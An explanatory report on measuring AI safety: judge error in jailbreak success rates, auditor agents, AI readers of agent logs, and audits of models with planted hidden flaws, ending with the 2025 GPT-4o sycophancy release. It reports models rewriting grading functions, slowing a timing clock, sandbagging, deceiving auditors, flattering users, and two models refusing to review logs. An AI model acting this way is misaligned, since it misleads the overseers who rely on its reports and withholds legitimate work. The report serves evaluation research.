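Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They consider a comparison of two rates meaningful if it meets two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires the underlying probabilities to be comparable, and measurement validity requires each rate to be a sound measurement of its own probability. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the coherence condition, however many patients took part.

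They found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of GCG with a method called Generation Exploitation. On a Llama 2 model, GCG had a success rate of 31 per cent and Generation Exploitation 89 per cent. But the comparison used one answer per request for GCG and 392 for Generation Exploitation, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98 per cent.

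To test the effect of repetition without any attack, Chouldechova and colleagues gave a smaller Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests in their original wording and sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature. For 83 per cent of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. In an earlier study of 17 attacks with about 50 attempts each, the best attack reached 88 per cent on the same model and most stayed below 60 per cent. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different judges, but anyone proposing a new attack should at least show that it works better than repeating the original request.

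Some of those 160 requests were barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. A model that gives helpful answers to barely harmful requests gets a worse safety score.

A judge's errors can also create a difference between two equally safe models. Let α be the true success rate, d the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

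dα + f(1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, 50 per cent of each model's answers are harmful, and the judge classifies about 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly. For one model, it flags 76 per cent of harmful answers and 16 per cent of harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 46 per cent. For the other, it flags 90 per cent of harmful answers and 30 per cent of harmless ones, which gives 60 per cent. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors and can't be detected from its overall accuracy.

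In practice, a judge's accuracy can vary with the model being tested. Two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report a judge's accuracy separately for each target and each method of attack.

### Changing what the auditor reads

The tester can affect a result as much as the judge. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri, in which an auditor agent invents a scenario and plays it out with the target. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each audited two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They looked for three behaviours in coding agents:

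- Harmful compliance: building something harmful when the request looks like part of an ordinary task.
- Reward hacking: making a project's checks report success without doing the work.
- Sycophancy: endorsing a faulty code change under pressure from the user.

In one condition, the auditor had only its instructions. In another, it could also browse the source files of a real program for inspiration. In a third, it could read transcripts of the same target taking an existing benchmark for a similar behaviour, along with the abstract of the benchmark's paper. The team ran 20 audits for each combination of behaviour, auditor–target pair and reading material. Three other models scored every transcript from 1 to 10, and the team averaged their scores.

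The clearest effects were on reward hacking:

| Auditor | Target | Instructions only | With codebase | With benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

One of these averages covers only 18 audits, because two transcripts were too long for one of the judges. The transcripts raised the score in all four pairs, while the codebase lowered it when Grok was the auditor. With GPT-5.6 as auditor, the scores were already close to the minimum, so they could not fall much further.

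Someone who saw only one of Grok 4.5's scores would conclude either that it rarely cheats (from the 1.7) or that it cheats at almost every opportunity (from the 9.1). The order of the two targets could also change. With Grok as auditor, the Grok target scored worse than the DeepSeek target on instructions alone and better with the codebase, though the confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

Slater and colleagues had expected transcripts to help by showing the auditors the target's habits. To test this explanation, they gave the auditors only the abstract, which reproduced most of the increase. The abstract describes how to provoke reward hacking by writing tests that contradict the task's instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. The auditors seem to have gained more from that description than from anything they read about the target.

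The team then tried five reward-hacking instructions that other researchers had written. With these, the transcripts made no difference, but a library of codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs. When the team rescored the same audits with the other researchers' yes-or-no rubric, both original effects still appeared, but neither was statistically significant. Slater and colleagues think this was probably because the scale was coarser.

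The experiment can't show why the codebase lowers the scores. The codebase may tie the auditor to one setting and leave less room for invention, which would make the audit a weaker search. Or it may make the scenario more realistic, and the target may cheat less when the work seems real. In that case, the lower score would be the better guide to actual use. With Grok as auditor, the judges did rate the reward-hacking scenarios as more realistic when the auditor had the codebase, with ratings rising from 6.8 to 8.3 for DeepSeek and from 6.3 to 7.5 for Grok.

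Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours. When GPT-5.6 audited for sycophancy, for example, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's score from 5.7 to 4.1 but raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. For harmful compliance, OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 from auditing unless it had the codebase, so the team could analyse only the pairs with Grok as auditor. They recommend trying several auditor models in a pilot before running a Petri study.

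### What agreement between judges means

Slater and colleagues measured how well their three judges agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to the transcripts at random. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Suppose two judges read 100 answers from the bank's assistant and each flags ten, seven of them the same. They disagree on six answers, while random flags would have produced about 18 disagreements, so alpha is about 0.67. The judges agree on 94 per cent of all the answers, but on only seven of the 13 that at least one of them flagged.

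In the Petri experiment, alpha was 0.63 for harmful compliance, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.75 for sycophancy. By a common convention, researchers should rely on a measure only if alpha is at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. This version of alpha gives more weight to larger differences in score, so much of the disagreement could come from a few transcripts on which the judges were far apart. Most of the disagreement involved one judge, MiniMax M2.5. The rankings by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 correlated at about 0.9 with each other, but at only 0.60 to 0.73 with MiniMax's.

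Disagreement this large is a serious problem for anyone who needs a verdict on a single transcript. It matters less for an average over 20 audits and three judges, and it is unlikely to explain a rise from 1.7 to 6.1. Alpha can also be low for the harmless reason that scores vary little. For realism, it was at most 0.15, largely because nearly all the scores fell in a narrow band.

High agreement doesn't make judges accurate, either. Two copies of the program that looks for refusal phrases would have an alpha of 1, and both would count the pizza-powered Tesla as a successful attack. Slater and colleagues did not collect scores from human judges, so their alphas measure only how much the three models agreed.

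### AI models as readers of agent logs

An agent that works for hours leaves a log that few people have time to read. Investigators of a security incident had to rely on other AI models to read such logs, and *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) then tested whether models could do this. The test used a collection of logs described in *MALT* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. Human reviewers had labelled part of the collection for misbehaviour.

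The labels cover two broad kinds of behaviour: reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). METR found 103 natural cases of reward hacking but no severe natural sandbagging. It therefore produced most of the sandbagging examples by instructing a model to sabotage its tasks, then used another model to remove mentions of the instruction from the written reasoning.

In the original test, METR set the alarm threshold so that the AI reader wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless logs. The best readers caught 87 per cent of the reward hacking and 78 per cent of the sandbagging. A year later, Hall and Thompson reran the test with two of the original models and three newer ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking but still only around 80 per cent of the sandbagging. They also wanted to try Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus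 5, but both refused to review the logs.

Every reader caught the cheating when OpenAI's o3, asked to build a system for solving a programming problem, rewrote the grading function so that every submission would pass. Other cases should have been easy to catch but weren't. An agent that was supposed to make a program run faster slowed the clock that timed it to a thousandth of its normal speed. In METR's original test, the o4-mini model gave that log a cheating score of 0 and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations".

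Sandbagging is harder to detect because a model that imitates a weaker one may leave no visible trace except in its reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning, readers became worse at catching sandbagging but stayed about as good at catching reward hacking. METR also warns that many of its sandbagging examples are obvious, so its detection rates may be too high for a model that hides its intentions better.

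### Why rare failures bring mostly false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent sounds small, but it applies to every harmless log, and almost all logs may be harmless. If π is the share of logs that contain a real failure, the share of alarms that are real is

dπ / [dπ + f(1 − π)]

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which analyses 8,600 sessions of real work by coding agents, provides a realistic value for π. In the public part of the data, 1.9 per cent of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the monitoring or review of its work without permission. The table shows the results for 100,000 logs if a reader catches 87 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless logs.

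| Share of logs with a real failure | Real failures | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,700 | 4,500 | 66% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,740 | 4,900 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 87 | 4,995 | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | about 9 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

A person who needed ten minutes per alarm would spend more than 800 hours checking the alarms in the last row to find nine failures. In the row above, a reader that caught every real case would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.7 to 2.0 per cent, because the false alarms come from the harmless logs. For half of the alarms in that row to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to below 0.09 per cent.

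METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent during an evaluation. At that rate, an evaluation with 500 harmless runs would produce 25 extra logs to read, but a company monitoring 100,000 sessions would have nearly 5,000. Lowering the alarm threshold to catch more real failures would add more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers appear very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of it.

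### Panels, spot checks and error correction

A noisy judge can still be useful if the auditor knows how it errs. One remedy is to take a majority vote from a panel of judges. If three judges each catch 87 per cent of failures and wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless logs, and their errors are independent, a majority vote would catch 95 per cent of failures and wrongly flag 0.7 per cent of harmless logs. In a set of 100,000 logs where 0.1 per cent contain real failures, false alarms would fall from 4,995 to about 720, and about one alarm in nine would be real.

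Taking a vote among judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes, which is less likely with different kinds of evaluator. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, six of the eight evaluators put the two Llama models within a point of each other, so a researcher who had run several would have noticed that the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI Moderation were outliers.

People can also check a sample of the judge's decisions. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the researchers wrote a detailed rubric, ran it on 100 random sessions, read cases the judge had rated severe and revised the rubric. They later had a second model write the best argument that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn a severe verdict. Such care is essential at these rates, because false alarms alone could account for the 1.9 per cent.

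Checking the flagged cases removes false alarms but does not find the failures that the judge missed. In the 0.1 per cent row of the table, 13 missed failures are among about 95,000 unflagged logs. Someone who read 1,000 of those logs at random would have a 13 per cent chance of finding at least one.

For a rate, the auditor can correct the arithmetic without finding every case. Rearranging the formula for judge error gives

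α = (measured rate − f) / (d − f)

In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, this correction turns both the 46 and the 60 per cent back into 50. To apply it, the auditor has to estimate d and f from answers that people have labelled, ideally separately for each target.

When failures are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate f changes the estimate a great deal. If 2 per cent of logs contain a failure, the reader in the table flags 6.6 per cent of them, and the formula recovers the 2 per cent. An auditor who thought f was 4 per cent would get an estimate of 3.2 per cent, and one who thought it was 6 per cent would get 0.8 per cent. METR's reviewers checked 1,014 harmless runs by hand, which is enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent to within about 1.3 percentage points. At a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the reader would flag 5.08 per cent of logs, compared with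 5.00 per cent if there were no failures. That difference is far too small to detect with a 1.3-point margin. The advantage that Hall and Thompson see in estimating prevalence therefore applies to fairly common behaviours.

Correction also assumes that the labels are right. If the people who labelled the sample counted the pizza-powered Tesla as harmful, the formula will adjust the judge's rate to match their view. Wan and colleagues found that labels also depend on what the annotator knows, because someone who can't program may not be able to tell whether malicious code would run.

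Better scoring also cannot make up for a test that never gave the target a reason to misbehave. When GPT-5.6 audited Grok 4.5 on instructions alone, the average reward-hacking score was 1.7, which may have been accurate for those 20 transcripts. The same auditor reached 6.1 after reading about a benchmark. Even a perfect judge could not have predicted that increase from the first 20 transcripts.

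## Audits of models with planted flaws

An auditor who finds three flaws in the bank's assistant can't tell whether those are most of its flaws or a small fraction. Calculating an audit's miss rate, the share of flaws it fails to find, requires knowing how many flaws exist, and nobody knows that for an ordinary model. Researchers therefore train a flaw into a model on purpose, keep it secret from the auditors, and check whether the auditors find it. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease.

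Suppose the bank makes ten copies of its assistant, plants a different flaw in each, and an auditor finds six of the flaws. The miss rate is 40 per cent. If the same auditor has found 12 flaws in the real assistant, and the miss rate there is also 40 per cent, the real assistant has about 20 flaws, of which about eight remain unfound. Software testers call this method error seeding. The estimate is good only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the natural ones.

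### The first blind auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the first blind auditing game in March 2025. Four human teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective, which was to exploit systematic errors in reward models. Reward models score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters, and a language model can learn to give answers that score well but that people don't want. The audited model did this and concealed it, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), which presents a copy of the model for other researchers to use.

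Three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send prompts through an API, the interface that developers offer to customers, did not. One method used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can try to label, such as "flattery". According to Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), teams identified the objective by inspecting which features became active.

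This suggests that access helps, but only one team worked through the API, and its failure could also have come from its own choices or bad luck. The result also counts only the teams that found one flaw, so it doesn't measure how many flaws a single team would find. Human teams can't repeat the audit once they know the answer, so later experiments often used AI auditors. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described agents that audited the same model.

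### Games with harmless decoys

When auditors know their model has a flaw, the audit can't test whether they would wrongly call a harmless model flawed. To test this, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, mixed flawed models with harmless ones. Their red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test of ability. The other three didn't, though some had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

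The blue team classified one model out of five correctly. It caught one sandbagger but cleared the other, Cedar, calling it "the only model that should be deployed". It also put the chance of sandbagging above 90 per cent for each of the three harmless models.

In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of one sandbagger, Cedar, and so exposed it. The team also withdrew its suspicion of one harmless model, but it lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger. It now had two of the five right, slightly fewer than the average of two and a half expected from coin tosses. Later analysis suggested that the same method would have caught the second sandbagger if the team had had time to try it on the right test. But training sometimes raised the scores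 of harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

Anthropic's own auditors did much better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). One person working with an auditor agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. The researchers conclude only that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

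| Audit | Auditors | Flawed models found | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | One model, found by three teams | None included |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | One human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same team | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person and an auditor agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

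None of these games gives a usable estimate of how often auditors miss flaws. If an auditor finds one of two flaws, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 1 to 99 per cent. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models (five of them from a practice game) and one blue team are too few to estimate a rate.

Some games also give the auditors help that they wouldn't have in practice. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), the blue team received pairs of models and had to decide which one was harmful and what it did wrong. Along the way, they got hints that revealed part of the unwanted behaviour. The bank's auditor has no hints and no harmless version of the assistant to compare it with.

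### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides enough models with planted flaws to measure how often audits succeed. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering every user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

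The team planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4, such as reports of evaluations that observed the behaviour. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team trained each one further not to admit it, at either a weaker or a stronger level. The fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two levels of this extra training give 56 models.

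The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's standing instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to submit ten guesses. Another model counted the audit as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 896 audits per configuration.

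Three of the tools change how the target produces text. Prefilling makes the target begin its answer with words the auditor chooses. User sampling makes it write the user's next message. This technique comes from the Marks game and can reveal what the target withholds as the assistant. Text completion makes the target continue raw text outside any conversation. The agent could use these tools one prompt at a time or in a scaffolded version, where a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results together.

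| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The miss rate was therefore 64.5 per cent with plain chat and 42 per cent with the best tool. Both figures depend on the generous scoring. An auditor that never contacted the target, but always listed flattery and agreeing with mistaken users among its ten guesses, would be right about two of the 14 behaviours, or 14 per cent. An audit can also count as successful when nine of its ten guesses are wrong. AuditBench has no harmless models, so it can't be used to measure how often an agent would report a flaw that isn't there. Because all 896 audits cover the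 same 14 behaviours, they are much better evidence about those behaviours than about others.

### Useful tools that did not help the agent

Before the full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool by itself. They passed its output to a model that had to guess the behaviour, and separately asked a judge that already knew the answer whether the output pointed to it. Some tools that did well in these tests barely helped the auditing agent, or made it perform worse. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and found three main reasons for it.

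In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never used it. With the plain version of a tool, the agent succeeded only about 15 per cent of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brought out. Scaffolding helped because it took over writing many different prompts. When the agent had prefilling, it often made the target begin with words that the target would probably have chosen anyway.

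A tool can also distract the agent using it. The agent could read transcripts and summaries of 50 of Petri's simulated conversations. Petri's default seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. The conversations did expose one model's habit of deferring to users even when they are wrong, and the agent identified it in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for plain chat. But for a model that withholds information when users might harm animals, the agent's successes fell from 60 with plain chat to 37 with Petri. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them spent those questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The 30.9 per cent figure therefore reflects one set of seeds and one way of using them.

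Honesty steering did even more harm. This tool adds a fixed set of numbers to the target's activations to push it towards honest answers. The steered models often confessed to misconduct they had never learned, and the agent followed these false leads.

The third reason is that recognising evidence is easier than forming the right hypothesis from it. One target cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder found closely related features, about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly excited during conversations, but agents mistook this for flattery and missed the planted behaviour.

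When an agent follows up a clue, the same tools can be very effective. With plain chat, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 audits of a model trained on documents. It found the bias in eight audits with the sparse autoencoder and in 15 with scaffolded text completion. User sampling exposed the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers, because when the model wrote the user's messages, it wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic.

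Human auditors can have the same trouble. Taylor and colleagues' blue team had probes, simple classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers but also reacted to harmless habits, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Relying on them would have made the team's verdicts somewhat better. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

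### The effect of how the flaw was planted

How a behaviour was trained into the model mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for models that learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it, compared with 22.2 per cent for models that learned it from conversations and had the stronger training.

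Scaffolded text completion leads almost entirely because of its results on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6 per cent of audits with the weaker training and 82.6 per cent with the stronger. Each of the four groups has 14 models, so the overall figure of 58.0 per cent implies a success rate of only about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. One likely reason is that a model trained on reports about its own behaviour will reproduce such reports when it continues raw text. Models with natural flaws are unlikely to have been trained on thousands of documents describing those flaws.

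The white-box tools, which read or alter the target's activations, showed a similar pattern. On models given the weaker training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for those trained on documents and left it at about 34 per cent for those trained on conversations. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 for conversations. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

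The model in the Marks game was trained on documents, an idea Sheshadri and colleagues took from that game, so it belongs on the easier side of this comparison. The game's success with sparse autoencoders may therefore be weaker evidence about other models than it seemed in 2025.

### How much access an auditor needs

The API team's failure in that game fits an earlier argument by Casper, Kolt and colleagues in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor who sees only answers has to guess which prompts matter, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the bank's assistant never gives a harmful answer, the model may be safe, or a filter may be blocking its harmful answers. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers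 to them without fixing the flaw.

White-box access lets an auditor search for failures with gradients, study the network's internals and fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. Companies are reluctant to grant most of this access because of trade secrets and privacy.

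AuditBench seems to contradict them, because its three best tools are all black-box and every white-box tool did worse. Part of the disagreement is about what "black-box" means. AuditBench uses plain chat to represent the access most commercial APIs offer. Text completion and user sampling need control over the hidden formatting that separates the user's messages from the assistant's, so an auditor who can only send chat messages can't use them.

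AuditBench also left out much of what Casper and colleagues asked for. None of its 13 configurations let the agent retrain the target, run a gradient search or read the training data. Retraining was the method that exposed Cedar. According to Goyal and colleagues, the successful team in the Marks game had the training data as well as the weights.

The two papers conflict over interpretability tools. Casper and colleagues expected the tools to help auditors diagnose problems, but in AuditBench the average white-box tool lowered the agent's success rate on the models that best resisted confessing. An ideal auditor would never do worse with more access, since it could ignore whatever didn't help. The agent, Haiku 4.5, wasn't ideal, so AuditBench is evidence about current tools used by a small model, and a better agent could get more from the same access.

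Goyal and colleagues studied how much each resource helps an auditor with a given task. Their auditor is a small neural network that learns from labelled examples, and they varied its size, its number of queries and what it could see inside the target. For the second and third tasks in the table, they measured the auditor's performance with the AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

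| Task | Gain from more access | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average scores from a small classifier | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10, if the auditor is large enough |
| Detect a developer who returns the classifier's answer to a different input | AUROC rises by about 0.19 from 0.50 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, given some access |
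| Detect lies by a language model | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the first hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and by 0.06 with them |

The first task resembles the audit of the bank's loan program. A gap between two averages depends only on the classifier's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them gains little by examining the classifier's internals. In the second task, a yes or no output contains no information about the input that produced it, and no number of queries supplied that information.

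The lie detection experiments used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers, the auditor reached an AUROC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. More data could therefore make up for most of the missing access, though on average not quite all of it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together, with separate requirements for each purpose.

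These auditors had labelled examples of what they were looking for, while the agents in AuditBench had to work out what was wrong. Goyal and colleagues' results therefore apply more to checking for known behaviours and estimating their frequency than to discovering new ones. They also tried a small step towards discovery, training lie detectors on models instructed to deceive and testing them on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows something. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the AUROC fell to about 0.5 on two of the models, and extra access made the detectors worse at catching it, perhaps because they had overfitted to the lies they were trained on.

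### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

The bank's estimate of eight unfound flaws was too low if its planted flaws were easier to find than the natural ones, and they may well have been. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training on a single behaviour changes a small, readable part of a network, while a natural flaw may be more spread out.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They tried to find the quirks with four white-box tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations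 in words.

The activation oracles' success still varied widely. The most realistic training method worked the quirk into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, and models trained this way were often among the hardest to read. The oracles also did badly on models that had learned a quirk from another model's answers, with an average success rate of 16.3 per cent, compared with 41.1 per cent for models trained directly. Most of these tests compared the flawed model with a clean version, which an auditor of a leading commercial model may not have.

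No simple correction follows from these results. The ranking of the training methods varied by quirk and between the two base models. Mixing in unrelated training data, which should make a quirk less conspicuous, lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

Planting a flaw can also damage the model, which makes the flaw harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined models that other researchers had released. Some had learned so thoroughly to answer yes or no that they gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, which blocks one of the most obvious ways to audit them. Among 19 small models, one white-box tool found the planted quirk more easily in those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

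Wang and colleagues planted biases in medical models and had an agent audit 163 of them. The biases concerned a patient's sex, age or race, such as prescribing lower doses to Asian patients. The agent found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. It did much better when the bias appeared in a model's written reasoning. Among models with the racial bias, those that had kept more medical knowledge revealed more about it. Among models with the bias about sex, however, those that had kept more conversational ability revealed less. These correlations point in different directions, so losing abilities doesn't simply make a model easier or harder to audit.

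Some models rarely show the flaw planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an untrained model did. Only seven passed. When a behaviour hardly ever appears, missing it is a smaller mistake than the auditor's score suggests. The untrained model in this comparison was Qwen 3 14B, which is smaller than the Llama model used for AuditBench's main results. All 56 Llama versions did show their planted behaviour more often than the untrained Llama.

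Natural flaws could also be harder to find than planted ones if a capable model tried to hide them. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors did worse when a model was set to deceive them, but mostly stayed as confident as before.

Researchers who use planted flaws accept most of these objections, and they usually respond by planting flaws in more ways. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on many kinds of model, because nobody knows which kind is most like a future commercial system. Szablewski and colleagues want each behaviour planted by several methods at matched strength. Wang and colleagues propose blending a flawed model's weights with those of the original model. In one example, this restored most of the medical knowledge the flawed model had lost and left its bias about as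 strong.

Testing more kinds of planted flaws shows how much a miss rate can vary, but not what it would be for natural flaws. AuditBench's averages give equal weight to four groups of models because its designers made the same number of each. If nine in ten natural flaws were like its hardest group and one in ten like its easiest, the same tools would find about 25 per cent of them. With the proportions reversed, they would find 48 per cent. Comparisons between tools are safer than absolute rates, but they can also change with the group, as the results for scaffolded text completion show. The most secure conclusions are negative, since there is little reason to trust a tool with a subtle flaw if it can't find a conspicuous planted one.

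People designed all of these flaws, but AuditBench also contained one that nobody had thought of. After the first round of audits, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted. They found that some models continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply. This happened in 20.3 per cent of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with the stronger training against confession. They traced it to a mistake in the training data, corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An agent that had ranked this fault first would have received no credit for it, because only the planted behaviour counted towards the score.

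## Behaviour in tests compared with behaviour in use

Experiments with planted flaws measure what auditors miss in a laboratory. Real failures are also evidence, because people can re-examine the tests the model passed and work out why they didn't detect the problem.

### A sycophantic update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

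OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check that the company ran before releases of this sort:

- Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.
- Hands-on sessions, informally called "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves well.
- Safety tests, mostly about users with malicious aims, along with questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
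- An A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those for the old one.

The results of the fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good test results and released the update because of the response from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

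The size of the output space had little to do with this failure, because OpenAI already knew which behaviour to test for. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's written rules for its models already discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the release process. Testing the model on a few hundred prompts that invite flattery, and scoring the answers with a rubric, might well have caught the change.

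The A/B test is harder to explain away because it used real people with real requests, which is what auditors usually want. Its weakness was that it used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to measure improvement, and the update had added such ratings to the signals that trained the model. OpenAI acknowledges that this feedback can favour agreeable answers. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice is good. If the bank trained its assistant on customer ratings, the assistant might learn to tell everyone that their loan prospects looked excellent, and a trial scored the same way would record that as an improvement.

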